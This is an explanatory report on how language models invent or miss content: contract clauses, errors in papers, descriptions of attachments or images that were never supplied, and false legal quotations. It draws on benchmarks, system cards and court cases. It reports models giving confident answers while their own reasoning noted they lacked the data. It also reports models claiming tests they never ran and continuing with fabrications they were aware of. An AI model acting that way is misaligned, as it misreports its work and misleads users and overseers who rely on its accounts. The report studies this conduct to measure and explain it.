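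Those scores combine two quantities. Recall, *R*, is the share of existing clauses that the model quoted in full. Precision, *P*, is the number of clauses quoted in full, divided by that number plus the number of clauses produced where none existed. The published scores are two different averages of them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.641 and an F2 of 0.672, which gives a precision of about 60% and a recall of about 69%. The test portion has 1,244 questions with a clause and 2,938 without one, so:

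rate of false clauses = *R* × (1/*P* − 1) × 1,244 / 2,938

For GPT-4.1 this comes to about 20%. The table gives the same calculation for four other models. The calculation assumes that Liu, Li and colleagues calculated their scores from all the questions together.

| Model | Produced a clause when there was none (calculated) | Replied "no related clause" when there was one (published) |
|---|---|---|
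| Gemma 3 4B | 84% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed version | 6% | 30.6% |

Among these five models, those that overlooked fewer clauses produced more clauses where there were none. The calculation suggests that Gemma scored 0% because it almost never replied that a clause was missing, though Liu, Li and colleagues call the score "an impressive result for a smaller open-source model". The same trade-off appeared when the uncompressed Qwen3 8B worked through intermediate steps before answering. Its rate of wrong "no related clause" replies fell from 25% to 11%, but its calculated rate of false clauses rose from 6% to 14%.

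In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) published both error rates for newer models. They ran four models three times on all 510 contracts, asking each time for all 41 types of clause. Their accuracy figures imply that an average contract lacks about 28 of the 41, which makes it possible to estimate the number of errors per contract.

| Model | Reported a clause that was absent | Missed a clause that was present | False clauses per contract (estimate) | Missed clauses per contract (estimate) |
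|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.4% | 10.8% | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 18.0% | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Yadav and Gurugubelli describe the false clauses as fabricated, but some may be real text in the wrong category. For example, a contract might exclude liability for indirect losses without setting a maximum amount. A model that quotes this passage as a cap on liability has misread real text rather than invented it.

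*Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) shows that this kind of error can be common. Tekin tested an older type of model that can only copy passages from the contract and so cannot invent a clause. It still returned text for 1,335 of the 2,938 questions with no answer (45.4%). Tekin had set it to catch as many real clauses as possible, so this rate is not comparable with those of newer models. Because a model can make this error by copying real text, the 8% to 19% in *LegalHalluLens* is an upper limit on how often the models tested there made up a whole clause. Finding the true figure would require checking which of the quoted passages appear in the contracts.

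Models can also invent part of a real clause. Yadav and Gurugubelli had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare the clauses that models had correctly detected with the lawyers' versions, and it marked 51% to 57% of them as wrong. One missing exception was enough to fail a clause. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's errors were conditions that the contract did not contain, so it invented conditions in roughly one in nine of the clauses it had correctly detected. Qwen3 32B more often left conditions out. No human checked Gemini's decisions, so these percentages are less reliable than the detection rates.

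### Clauses that the model misses

A missed clause can do more harm than an invented one, and it is harder to notice. If a model invents a cap on liability, a lawyer can look for the clause in the contract and find that it isn't there, but if the model misses a real cap, there is no quotation to check and the lawyer has to search the contract to discover the mistake.

Overall accuracy can hide these omissions. Of the four models that Yadav and Gurugubelli tested, Llama 3.3 70B reported the fewest false clauses and had the highest accuracy, 89%. But a model that always answered "not present" would score about 68%, because most of the clauses are absent. Llama missed 53% of numeric clauses, such as caps on liability and minimum purchases, and correctly reported fewer than one in eight.

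Tekin gives an extreme example. One of the 41 clause types requires a company to deposit its source code with a third party. The system returned nothing for this type in any of the 102 test contracts, so its rate of false clauses for the type was 0%. But one contract did have such a clause, in five passages, and the system missed all five.

A buyer checking a company's contracts before a takeover may therefore prefer Gemini 3 Flash, which produces five false clauses per contract, to Llama, which produces two. A reviewer can delete a false clause in a few minutes, but the buyer may not learn about a clause the model missed until after the sale. A legal team that handles thousands of routine contracts might prefer Llama, because deleting false clauses could take too much time.

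### Errors in papers and reports

A request to find errors is harder to score than a question about a clause, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real document. Researchers either collect documents with known errors or plant errors themselves. In both cases they must decide what to do when a model reports an error that is not on their list.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91. Son and colleagues counted the rest as false alarms and considered it very unlikely that the models were finding real errors outside the 91.

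Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, checked this assumption on their own material. Financial experts planted one inconsistency in each of 375 test documents, such as a total that did not match the rows above it. GPT-5 found 64% of them. Reviewers also examined other inconsistencies GPT-5 reported. In a sample of the financial, economic and general documents, 52.5% were real. In 50 research papers on language technology, 136 of 196 were real, and the papers' authors had missed them.

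A reported error that nobody planted may therefore be real. The 6.1% from Son and colleagues is best read as a minimum, although the two studies looked for different kinds of error. Son and colleagues covered errors that could overturn a result, while many of the errors in the second study were small mismatches that did not affect a paper's conclusions. The judgements were also difficult, and the financial experts agreed on only 59% of the reported inconsistencies before discussing them.

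Newer models find more of the planted inconsistencies. In *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), an update from Kensho, where Lovering and colleagues work, GPT-5.5 scored 76%. The model found 92% of the inconsistencies in short reports on employment statistics but 60% in bond disclosures, which are much longer. In the original study, the scores of the two best models fell by 2.6 percentage points for every additional 10,000 tokens, after adjustment for the source and type of inconsistency.

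Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Lovering and colleagues also tested models on 45 financial reports in which analysts had already found errors, most of them in long tables. The best results on these reports were 7% to 11%. GPT-5 did better on 25 research papers whose authors had later corrected an inconsistency, finding it in 12.

When a document has few real errors, most or all of the errors a model reports can be false. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looked for contradictions in a model specification, a document that sets out how an AI model should behave. Two methods that gave a model access to the whole specification reported 9 and 16 contradictions, and the researchers rejected all 25 after checking them by hand. Often the model had found two passages that seemed to conflict but missed a nearby exception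 that reconciled them. In those cases the model misread the document but did not invent text, since both passages were there. Another method, which had the model compare smaller groups of rules, reported 221 contradictions, of which three were real.

### Invented errors in batches of papers

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of fabrication during a review. They planted three errors in each of 150 published papers on supply chains and medicine: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "fragile" in place of "robust"), and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then asked the free version of Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

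| Papers given at a time | Papers | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Seven in one batch, three in another | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Eight in each of six batches | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the batches of eight, Gemini returned tables of errors in the requested format without reporting that it had been unable to complete the review. The tables included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", phrases that appear in none of the papers. Each invented error came with a page number, the supposed original wording and an explanation, so it had the same form as a real finding.

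The inventions resembled the absurd phrases that Parekh and colleagues had planted. Where they had inserted "volcano dance" in one paper, Gemini reported "disco dance". The researchers suggest that the model had part of the text and filled in the rest.

The study's main weakness is that Gemini had to fetch every paper through a link. It may have received all eight papers and failed to handle that much text, or some of the links may have failed without warning. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that both explanations fit the results. When they advise keeping batches small, they assume that the amount of text was at least part of the problem.

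The results by batch size make that assumption doubtful. Gemini found 15 of the 21 errors in the batch of seven papers, but no more than two of 24 in any batch of eight. One more paper is unlikely to have caused so large a drop. Failed links would explain it better, and so would a build-up of text if the six batches shared a conversation. Parekh and colleagues also tested only one model and scored one run in each setting, so the evidence is limited.

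The results for single papers are also uncertain. In one of the two papers, Gemini reported six errors, none of them planted. Parekh and colleagues did not check whether these were real mistakes already in the paper. The findings of Lovering and colleagues suggest they could be.

If the links did fail, Gemini was describing errors in papers it had never received, and the number of papers may not have mattered. To separate the two explanations, Parekh and colleagues propose keeping the number of papers the same and comparing links with text placed directly in the context window.

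## Analyses of documents that were never supplied

Parekh and colleagues could not tell whether Gemini had received the papers it claimed to review. A more direct test is to ask a model about material that was deliberately withheld. Some models then describe, analyse or quote the missing material, which is missing-document fabrication. Every specific detail in such a reply is invented, even one that happens to be right, because the model had nothing to read. Measured rates range from 6% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the kind of material and the wording of the request.

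### How a document fails to arrive

A language model can read a file only after a chat service or a company's own software receives it, converts it into text or images, and places the result in the context window beside the user's request. The user sees an attachment icon and assumes that these steps worked.

In the simplest case, someone writes "please check the attached lease" and forgets to attach it. Business software can also omit the document. It often builds requests from a template, a fixed set of instructions with a slot for the document. If the program looks for the lease under a misspelt field name, the model receives a blank or the name of the slot instead of the lease.

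Other programs send the filename and load the contents in a separate step, which can fail without a warning. Some give the model a tool for opening files, so the model has no text until it uses the tool.

Scans cause a less obvious failure. A scanned PDF looks normal on screen, but it is usually a set of page images that contain no text characters. An extractor, the program that pulls text out of a file, returns nothing from these pages unless the software also converts the images to text or sends them to a model that can read them. Many programs treat the empty result as valid and carry on.

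Extraction can also miss part of a document. A Word file is a compressed folder of smaller files, with the main text in one and footers in others. The text in text boxes is stored in the markup for drawings. A simple extractor that collects only the ordinary paragraphs of the main text skips footers and text boxes, and sometimes tables.

| Failure | What reaches the model |
|---|---|
| Forgotten attachment | The request, including the words "the attached lease" |
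| Unfilled template | The request, with a blank or a field name in place of the lease |
| Filename without contents | The request and the filename |
| Scan with no text | The request, usually the filename, and an empty document |
| Incomplete extraction | Most of the lease, with no mark where text is missing |

Incomplete extraction differs from the other failures because the model cannot detect it. Suppose a text box in the lease bars the tenant from leaving in the first year. If the extractor skips the box, the model may report that the lease has no such restriction. That reply is faithful to the extracted text but wrong about the lease, and the model did not fabricate anything. In the other four cases, the request contains a clue because it refers to a document that isn't there.

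### Why a filename and a question are enough

Suppose the tenant uploads a scan called "Lease_Flat3_signed_2025.pdf" and asks, "How much notice do I have to give under the break clause?" A break clause lets one side end a lease early. The extractor finds no text, so the model receives only its general instructions, the filename and the question.

These contain a surprising amount of information. The filename implies a recent, signed lease of a flat. The question implies that the user is the tenant, that the lease has a break clause and that the clause sets a notice period. The model also has general patterns from the many leases and guides to leases in its training data. It could reply with a clause like this one, which is invented for illustration:

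> 14.2 The Tenant may end this Agreement at any time after the first six months by giving the Landlord not less than sixty (60) days' written notice.

Everything in the clause is conventional: the decimal numbering, the capital letters for the parties, the phrase "not less than" and the number written twice. A model that knows how leases are usually worded can produce it without having seen this lease.

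The first few words of the reply strongly affect the rest, because the model generates each token from the text so far. A reply that begins "I can't see any text in" is likely to continue with a request for a readable copy, while one that begins "Under clause" will probably continue with a number and then a rule. The invented clause is then part of the context window, and later text tends to agree with it. If the tenant asks what else clause 14 covers, the model can supply a 14.3 that fits with 14.2. The two clauses will look as if they came from one document, but they agree only because the model generated the second from text that included the first.

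A fabricated detail may also be correct. If half of similar leases require sixty days' notice, a model that always answers "sixty" will be right half the time. A tenant who checked only that number might conclude that the model had read the lease. The landlord's name or the exact rent would be a better check, since a model is unlikely to guess either correctly.

### Tests with missing images

The best-known early measurement comes from OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, its report on testing the model. OpenAI asked models questions about images that had been removed. Its earlier model o3 still answered 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. The fall suggested that a developer could eliminate most of the behaviour from one generation to the next.

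Later results were much less encouraging. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that refer to an image and sent them to models without any images. The set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, circuit diagrams, birds and handwriting. One question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". Where a question could make sense without a picture, the researchers added "Answer based on the image."

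They call a confident description of an absent image a mirage. They had GPT-5 check whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and counted every reply that did neither as a mirage. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Some newer models had higher rates than their predecessors.

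The scoring rule probably inflates the rate a little. It would count a reply as a mirage if the model declined a medical question on safety grounds without mentioning the image. But it doesn't count a reply that hedges slightly and then describes a picture in detail. The printed examples leave little doubt that the main effect is real. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342", and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 wrote a formal report on a chest X-ray and found it normal.

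GPT-5 was among the models with high rates, so OpenAI's 9% on a different set of questions did not carry over to this test. A short question about "this plant" may lead a model to guess more often than a detailed question about a chart does. Asadi and colleagues also ran some models with little or no reasoning before the answer, which may have contributed to the difference.

### Telling the model that a file exists

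The wording around a question changed the rate a great deal. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a common instruction, meant to keep answers tied to the image, that told the model to base its statements on "the visual evidence in the data". With no image supplied, the rate rose, and most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. A similar line in a contract-review template, telling the model to rely only on the attached document, may have the same effect when the attachment is missing. The size of that effect can't be inferred from tests with images, but it would be cheap to test.

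Models produced fewer mirages in the companies' chat products than through their APIs, and Asadi and colleagues infer that the chat products have some protection against the problem. That protection failed when the researchers put "Number of attachments: 1" before the question, and mirage rates in the chat products rose to similar levels. The same line also greatly increased mirages through the APIs.

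This finding is the most relevant to lost documents. When an upload fails halfway, the software may still pass the model a filename or an attachment count. The model then has evidence that a file exists but none of its contents. Forgetting to attach a file could therefore be safer than attaching a scan with no text, because a forgotten file gives the model no such evidence.

### What the model fills in

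The content that models invent also depends on the kind of request. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that one medical image was attached, when none was, and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Replies of "normal" and replies with no diagnosis were both common, but diagnoses of disease outnumbered them overall. Frequent answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

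A plausible explanation is that people seldom ask for a diagnosis of a healthy mole, so most text about diagnosis is about disease. A request to review a contract for risks could skew the reply in the same way. Published contract reviews tend to discuss one-sided indemnities and automatic renewals, so a model with no contract to read might report those. Asadi and colleagues did not test contracts, so this is only a prediction.

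They also measured how accurately models answered six standard tests of image and video understanding without any images. Four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. On a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 questions (44%) correctly without the images, compared with 61.5% with them. Each question had up to five options, so picking at random would score about 20%. The accuracy above chance came from the wording of the questions and the model's general knowledge.

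Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading image models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from those in the answer key.

These scores partly reflect flaws in the tests, whose questions reveal more than their designers intended. Some of the questions may also have been in the larger models' training data. But ordinary requests also contain clues, as the tenant's question did. A correct and well-explained answer is therefore weak evidence that a model received the document.

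### Anthropic's tests with missing attachments

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has tested requests closer to the tenant's. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, each prompt lacks something it refers to. A template has an unfilled slot, or the user names an attachment that isn't there or mentions an earlier conversation that never took place. The right response is to point out the gap and ask for the missing material.

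The other set consists of requests to run code, read a file, send a command to a computer or query a database when the model has no tool for doing so. Anthropic found that earlier models often wrote out an imaginary request to a tool and then an imaginary result. This form of fabrication is particularly troublesome because, if a model writes the supposed contents of a lease into its own context window, it can then quote them accurately, and its final answer will agree with a "file" that it produced itself.

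Anthropic presented the April rates in a chart and gave no figures in the text. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the card, lists Mythos Preview as avoiding fabrication on 93.8% of the prompts with missing context, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic confirmed the first figure in a later card, where it gave 94%. The second figure was read from the chart and has not been confirmed.

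Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) gives results for four models on the same two tests. The table shows these results converted to fabrication rates.

| Model | Fabricated when a reference was missing | Fabricated when a tool was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 18% | 13% |

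Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, yet it fabricated a response to about 90 of the 500 prompts with missing references (18%). That was twice as many as Opus 4.8 and three times as many as Mythos Preview. The sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The smaller differences among the other three models might be due to chance. The result also matters to the general public, because Fable 5, the publicly released version, is the same model with extra safeguards.

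### Why the prompts were unusually hard

Anthropic built the test by looking for prompts on which one model, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to fabricate. This makes the test difficult for later models, but it distorts the figures in two ways.

First, the test is biased against Opus 4.6. Suppose two equally reliable models each fabricate on 500 of 5,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 500 prompts that the first model failed, that model will score very badly when retested on them. The second will fabricate on about 50 of them, or 10%, and appear far more reliable. An improvement over Opus 4.6 on this test therefore partly reflects how Anthropic chose the prompts.

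But selection is only part of the explanation. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Opus 4.6 avoided fabrication on 26.0% of the prompts with missing tools, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on 35.1%. Anthropic did not choose the prompts because Opus 4.5 had failed on them, so Opus 4.5's low score suggests that closely related models fail on many of the same requests.

Second, the rates don't describe ordinary use. Mythos 5 fabricated on 18% of prompts that had already led another model to fabricate, so its rate on all requests with a missing attachment is probably lower. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many prompts Anthropic tested to find these 500, and how often Mythos 5 fabricates on the prompts Anthropic left out.

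The set also combines missing attachments, empty slots and references to conversations that never happened into one score. A model could be very good at noticing a missing file but poor at noticing that it has never spoken to the user before.

### Why a more capable model did worse

Anthropic's explanation is that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. On this account, the inclination helped it answer more general knowledge questions correctly than earlier models did, but also led to more invented replies when a request depended on something missing.

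A general readiness to answer is a reasonable but incomplete explanation. On three of Anthropic's four knowledge tests, Mythos Preview gave wrong answers about as often as Mythos 5, and both did so more often than Opus 4.8. If that readiness were the whole cause, Mythos Preview should also have done badly when references were missing, but it had the lowest fabrication rate of the four models.

Another test in the June card suggests that the form of the request matters. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the exact command to operate a program that was not in its training data, and gave it no way to look the command up. Mythos 5 responded in every case that it did not know. This kind of request tests whether the model has learnt something. A request to "summarise the attached lease" assumes that the lease is attached, so the model has to detect that it is missing without being asked to check.

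### Later Claude models

In its next two cards, Anthropic reported a broader measure. An investigator model holds thousands of simulated conversations with the model under test, and a judge model scores each one for dozens of faults. One of these is "input hallucination", which covers invented or seriously distorted accounts of files, tool results and earlier messages. The measure therefore combines misreading with fabrication, and covers both supplied and missing material. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

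By this measure, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports an improvement over Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a slightly higher rate of invented inputs than in other recent Claude models, though the difference is small enough to be noise. Opus 5 matched or beat those models on every other measure of misleading users, so general progress on honesty did not extend to invented inputs.

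Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that card on the forum LessWrong, lists fewer hallucinated inputs among the improvements over Mythos 5. It also notes that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer only 2% of the questions in a test of general knowledge. A model can evidently get better at handling its inputs while still rarely declining to answer from memory. The improvement is encouraging, but it does not show how far the 18% rate for missing references has fallen.

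Anthropic also found fabrication when it reviewed its models' behaviour during training. In transcripts from Sonnet 5's training, invented information became clearly more common, especially when the task did not provide enough information to solve it. Opus 5 sometimes made up missing inputs instead of pointing out that they were missing, and sometimes invented the contents of files. Anthropic drew on summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes for Opus 5 but gave no rate for either behaviour.

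Models also invent accounts of their own work. Anthropic reports that, during internal use, Mythos 5 claimed to have tested a piece of work from end to end when it had not, and reported a security problem based on a test it never ran. A user who reads "I checked all 40 pages of the lease" faces the same difficulty as one who reads an invented clause, because both statements describe a document the model may never have received.

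### How often models quote an absent contract

None of these measurements gives a separate rate for quoting a contract that the model never received. Anthropic's set of missing references tests the most similar situation, because it includes attachments that users named but did not supply. But a model can fail that test without quoting anything, for example by giving general advice as if it had read the file.

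The handwriting questions in Phantom-0 are the closest task to quoting a missing contract, because transcribing a note means reproducing its exact words. Asadi and colleagues asked models to transcribe a note but supplied none. Gemini 3 Pro returned a reminder to check the expiry date on some milk, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro returned an apology from someone who was "just not strong enough". When asked what language a newspaper was in, Gemini 3 Pro answered Spanish and named two mastheads as evidence. At a lower reasoning setting, the same model answered Chinese and quoted phrases in Chinese characters.

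These examples show that models will produce exact wording from a source they do not have. They are not enough to estimate how often this happens with contracts, because each category has only ten questions and a note could say almost anything, while a contract follows stricter conventions. Those conventions might make a model more likely to invent a clause, and they would make the clause harder to recognise as invented.

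Measuring the rate of fabrication would be straightforward. A researcher could write several hundred requests to quote a particular clause and send each in four forms: with the contract, with only its filename, with an empty file, and with no sign of an attachment. Any quotation given in response to the last three would be fabricated, so no judge would need to compare it with a source. Comparing the forms would also show how much a filename affects the rate.

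### A lie, an error or indifference to truth

People who discover that a model has quoted a contract it never received often say that it lied. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Whether a model can believe or intend anything is disputed, but evidence can help answer the narrower question of whether, before writing the quotation, the model detected that the document was missing.

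Anthropic treats these replies mainly as errors. It distinguishes mistakes about the world, such as a wrong date, from mistakes about the model's own situation, such as responding to an attachment that nobody provided, and calls the second kind "a self-awareness problem". On this view, the model quotes clause 14.2 because it has failed to detect that the file is empty.

An experiment by Asadi and colleagues gives this view some support. They asked GPT-5.1 questions without the images, first with no comment and then with a sentence saying that the image had been removed and telling the model to guess and write out its reasons. Its accuracy fell on all three tests when it was told that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when warned, and otherwise proceeds as though an image were there. They acknowledge that the evidence is indirect. The instruction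 to guess or the instruction to write out reasons could also have changed the results.

Models sometimes fabricate an answer even when their reasoning states that they lack the necessary documents. During Sonnet 5's training, Anthropic found an example in which a user asked the model for the total price of three water heaters and wanted only a dollar figure. The answer depended on government tables, a manufacturer's catalogue and a shop's website, none of which the model could reach. In its reasoning, which the user would not normally see, the model called its estimate "pure speculation without actual data access". It considered several totals, from $7,497 to $8,700, then answered "$8,400.00" without mentioning that it lacked the data.

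The instruction to give only a number arguably left the model no room for a warning. In an example from Anthropic's review of Opus 5, the model did have room for one. It was given a puzzle about folding a cube and could not make out the diagram clearly. It reasoned that the usual answer to such puzzles is B, so it would go with B. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonal lines consistent when the cube was folded, as if it had worked this out.

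The review on LessWrong adds that when Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the model was aware of a fabrication and continued anyway. This is the best evidence for calling some fabrications lies, but it does not show that the model aimed to deceive. Training that rewards giving an answer more than admitting the lack of one could produce the same behaviour, and a model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it reached its reply.

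The word "bullshit" implies indifference to truth but leaves open the question of intention. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued for the term in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) and in an opinion article for Scientific American. Two models' answers to the histology question in Phantom-0 fit their account well. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide that did not exist, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the features that had supposedly identified it.

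But complete indifference to truth would not produce the results that Anthropic measured. Mythos Preview avoided fabrication on 94% of prompts with a missing reference and Mythos 5 on 82%, so both models' replies depend largely on whether the material is there. A supporter of the "bullshit" view could answer that asking for a missing file is just another pattern learnt in training. That may be true, but a model that reliably responds to whether a file exists is, for practical purposes, not indifferent to that important fact.

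The right description depends on the case. "Error" fits when nothing in the model's reasoning indicates that the document is missing. If the reasoning does include that fact and the reply conceals it, "lie" is a fair description of the conduct, even if the intention behind it remains uncertain. The tenant can't tell which happened from the reply alone, because the invented clause 14.2 would read the same either way.

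A test that Anthropic uses for general knowledge could help show whether a model failed to notice that a document was empty or noticed and did not say so. The test asks a model whether a made-up concept exists, and then asks how people usually apply it, which assumes that it does. Anthropic counts the model as dishonest if it rejects the concept the first time but answers as if it were real the second. With an empty scan of a lease, a tester could ask in one conversation whether the file contains any readable text, and in another what the break clause says. A model that answers "no" to the first question but quotes clause 14.2 in reply to the second is able to detect the gap but did not report it. The tester would still need to look at the model's reasoning, since the model may not have checked the file when the question assumed that it contained a lease.

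## Invented quotations and references in law, news, medicine and research

A tenant who doubts a model's quotation of clause 14.2 can check the lease. Checking is harder once someone has copied a model's quotation into a court brief, a news story or a medical paper, because readers never see the conversation that produced it and many don't have the source. They reasonably take quotation marks to mean that somebody wrote exactly those words.

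### Four kinds of false quotation

A quotation can be wrong in its words, its source or both. Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others.

| Kind of error | What is real | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Real quotation with changed words | The source and most of the wording | Comparing the quotation with the source word by word |
| Invented quotation from a real source | The source | Searching the source for the quotation |
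| Real quotation credited to the wrong source | The words and the named source, but not the link between them | Searching the named source, since a general web search would find the words elsewhere |
| Quotation from a source that does not exist | Nothing | Looking up the source |

Changing the words of a real quotation is a misreading. The other three errors are fabrications, even when the words are genuine, because the model invented the connection between the words and the source.

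The best-known example of invented sources comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline that a New York court decided in June 2023. According to Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a document citing, with quotations, at least six decisions that no court had issued. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

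Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, a guide for litigators, calls invented cases the easiest kind of hallucination to catch. A search for the case's name finds nothing, so nobody has to read an opinion to discover the error.

The same search doesn't expose an invented quotation attributed to a real case. In *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime*, also in New York, the lead lawyer looked up the cited decisions in LexisNexis, a legal database, and confirmed that they existed and were relevant. But the lawyers admitted that nobody had compared the quotations with the opinions, in a court filing excerpted in *Reminder* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

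Invented quotations are often plausible. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a filing that quoted the US Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct. The quoted words are not in the decision, but the decision does concern that power, so a lawyer who knew the case would have had little reason to doubt the quotation.

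A web search can mislead when a real quotation is credited to the wrong source. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reported that a lawyer, already explaining earlier citation errors to a judge, attributed a passage to *Mata*. The judge found that the passage was not in *Mata* and traced it, through Google, to a 2023 article about that case. A search for the words alone would have found them in a text on the right subject. The judge did not establish whether a language model was responsible, and a careless person could have made the same mistake.

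Small changes of wording are the hardest errors to see. To test software that checks citations, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson took real quotations from appeal briefs and replaced one or two words with near-synonyms. In one example, "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions", a change that a reader would notice only by comparing the two closely.

### How many court cases involve invented material

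Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began his database in 2025 to find out how common the problem was. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which the use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) reported 719 cases in mid-December 2025. The database had 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

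Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October and found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases, about two thirds, came from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these, and lawyers for 587.

The number of new cases may have begun to fall. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in just over half of the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools.

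Some of this decline may disappear as more cases are added to the database. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. But the database held only 719 cases in mid-December 2025. If all these figures count the same thing, Charlotin must have added around 200 older cases after that, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

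It is also unclear how steadily the models have improved. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which was the default for free ChatGPT users at some time between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The rate was about 25% for GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for GPT-4o versions from mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

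These rates are per citation, so if errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one false one at the GPT-4o rate and 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which makes checking slower. Still, the newest model in the experiment was from late 2025, so Charlotin could be right that later models explain part of the fall in 2026.

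### How often quotations are the problem

Charlotin's database labels false quotations separately from invented and misrepresented cases. The published summaries do not give the share of entries with false quotations, but anyone can download the entries and calculate it. Social Science Space lists false quotations among the frequent types of error, with fabricated citations the most common.

Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, an earlier analysis of 342 American cases, gives a rough idea of how the errors divide. It found that 91% of the cases involved invented cases or citations, and more than half of those also had other kinds of error. At most 9% therefore involved a false quotation or a misrepresented decision without an invented case or citation.

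That small share may reflect how errors are detected more than what models write. An invented case is the easiest error to find, so courts will catch a larger fraction of invented cases than of altered quotations. As lawyers learn to look up every case before filing, more of the remaining errors should be ones that a lookup misses.

Some courts have noticed such a shift. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (reported in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The California Court of Appeal (2025) had already published a ruling on an otherwise unremarkable employment dispute because nearly all the legal quotations in one side's opening brief were fabricated.

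In May 2026 three lawyers apologised to a federal judge in California for a motion containing "phantom" quotations. One of them had drafted the motion with Anthropic's Claude and blamed a tight deadline, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026).

### Leiske v. Kidd

*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate disputes, shows why correcting a false quotation takes more than changing its punctuation. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) describes what happened in a letter to the lawyers.

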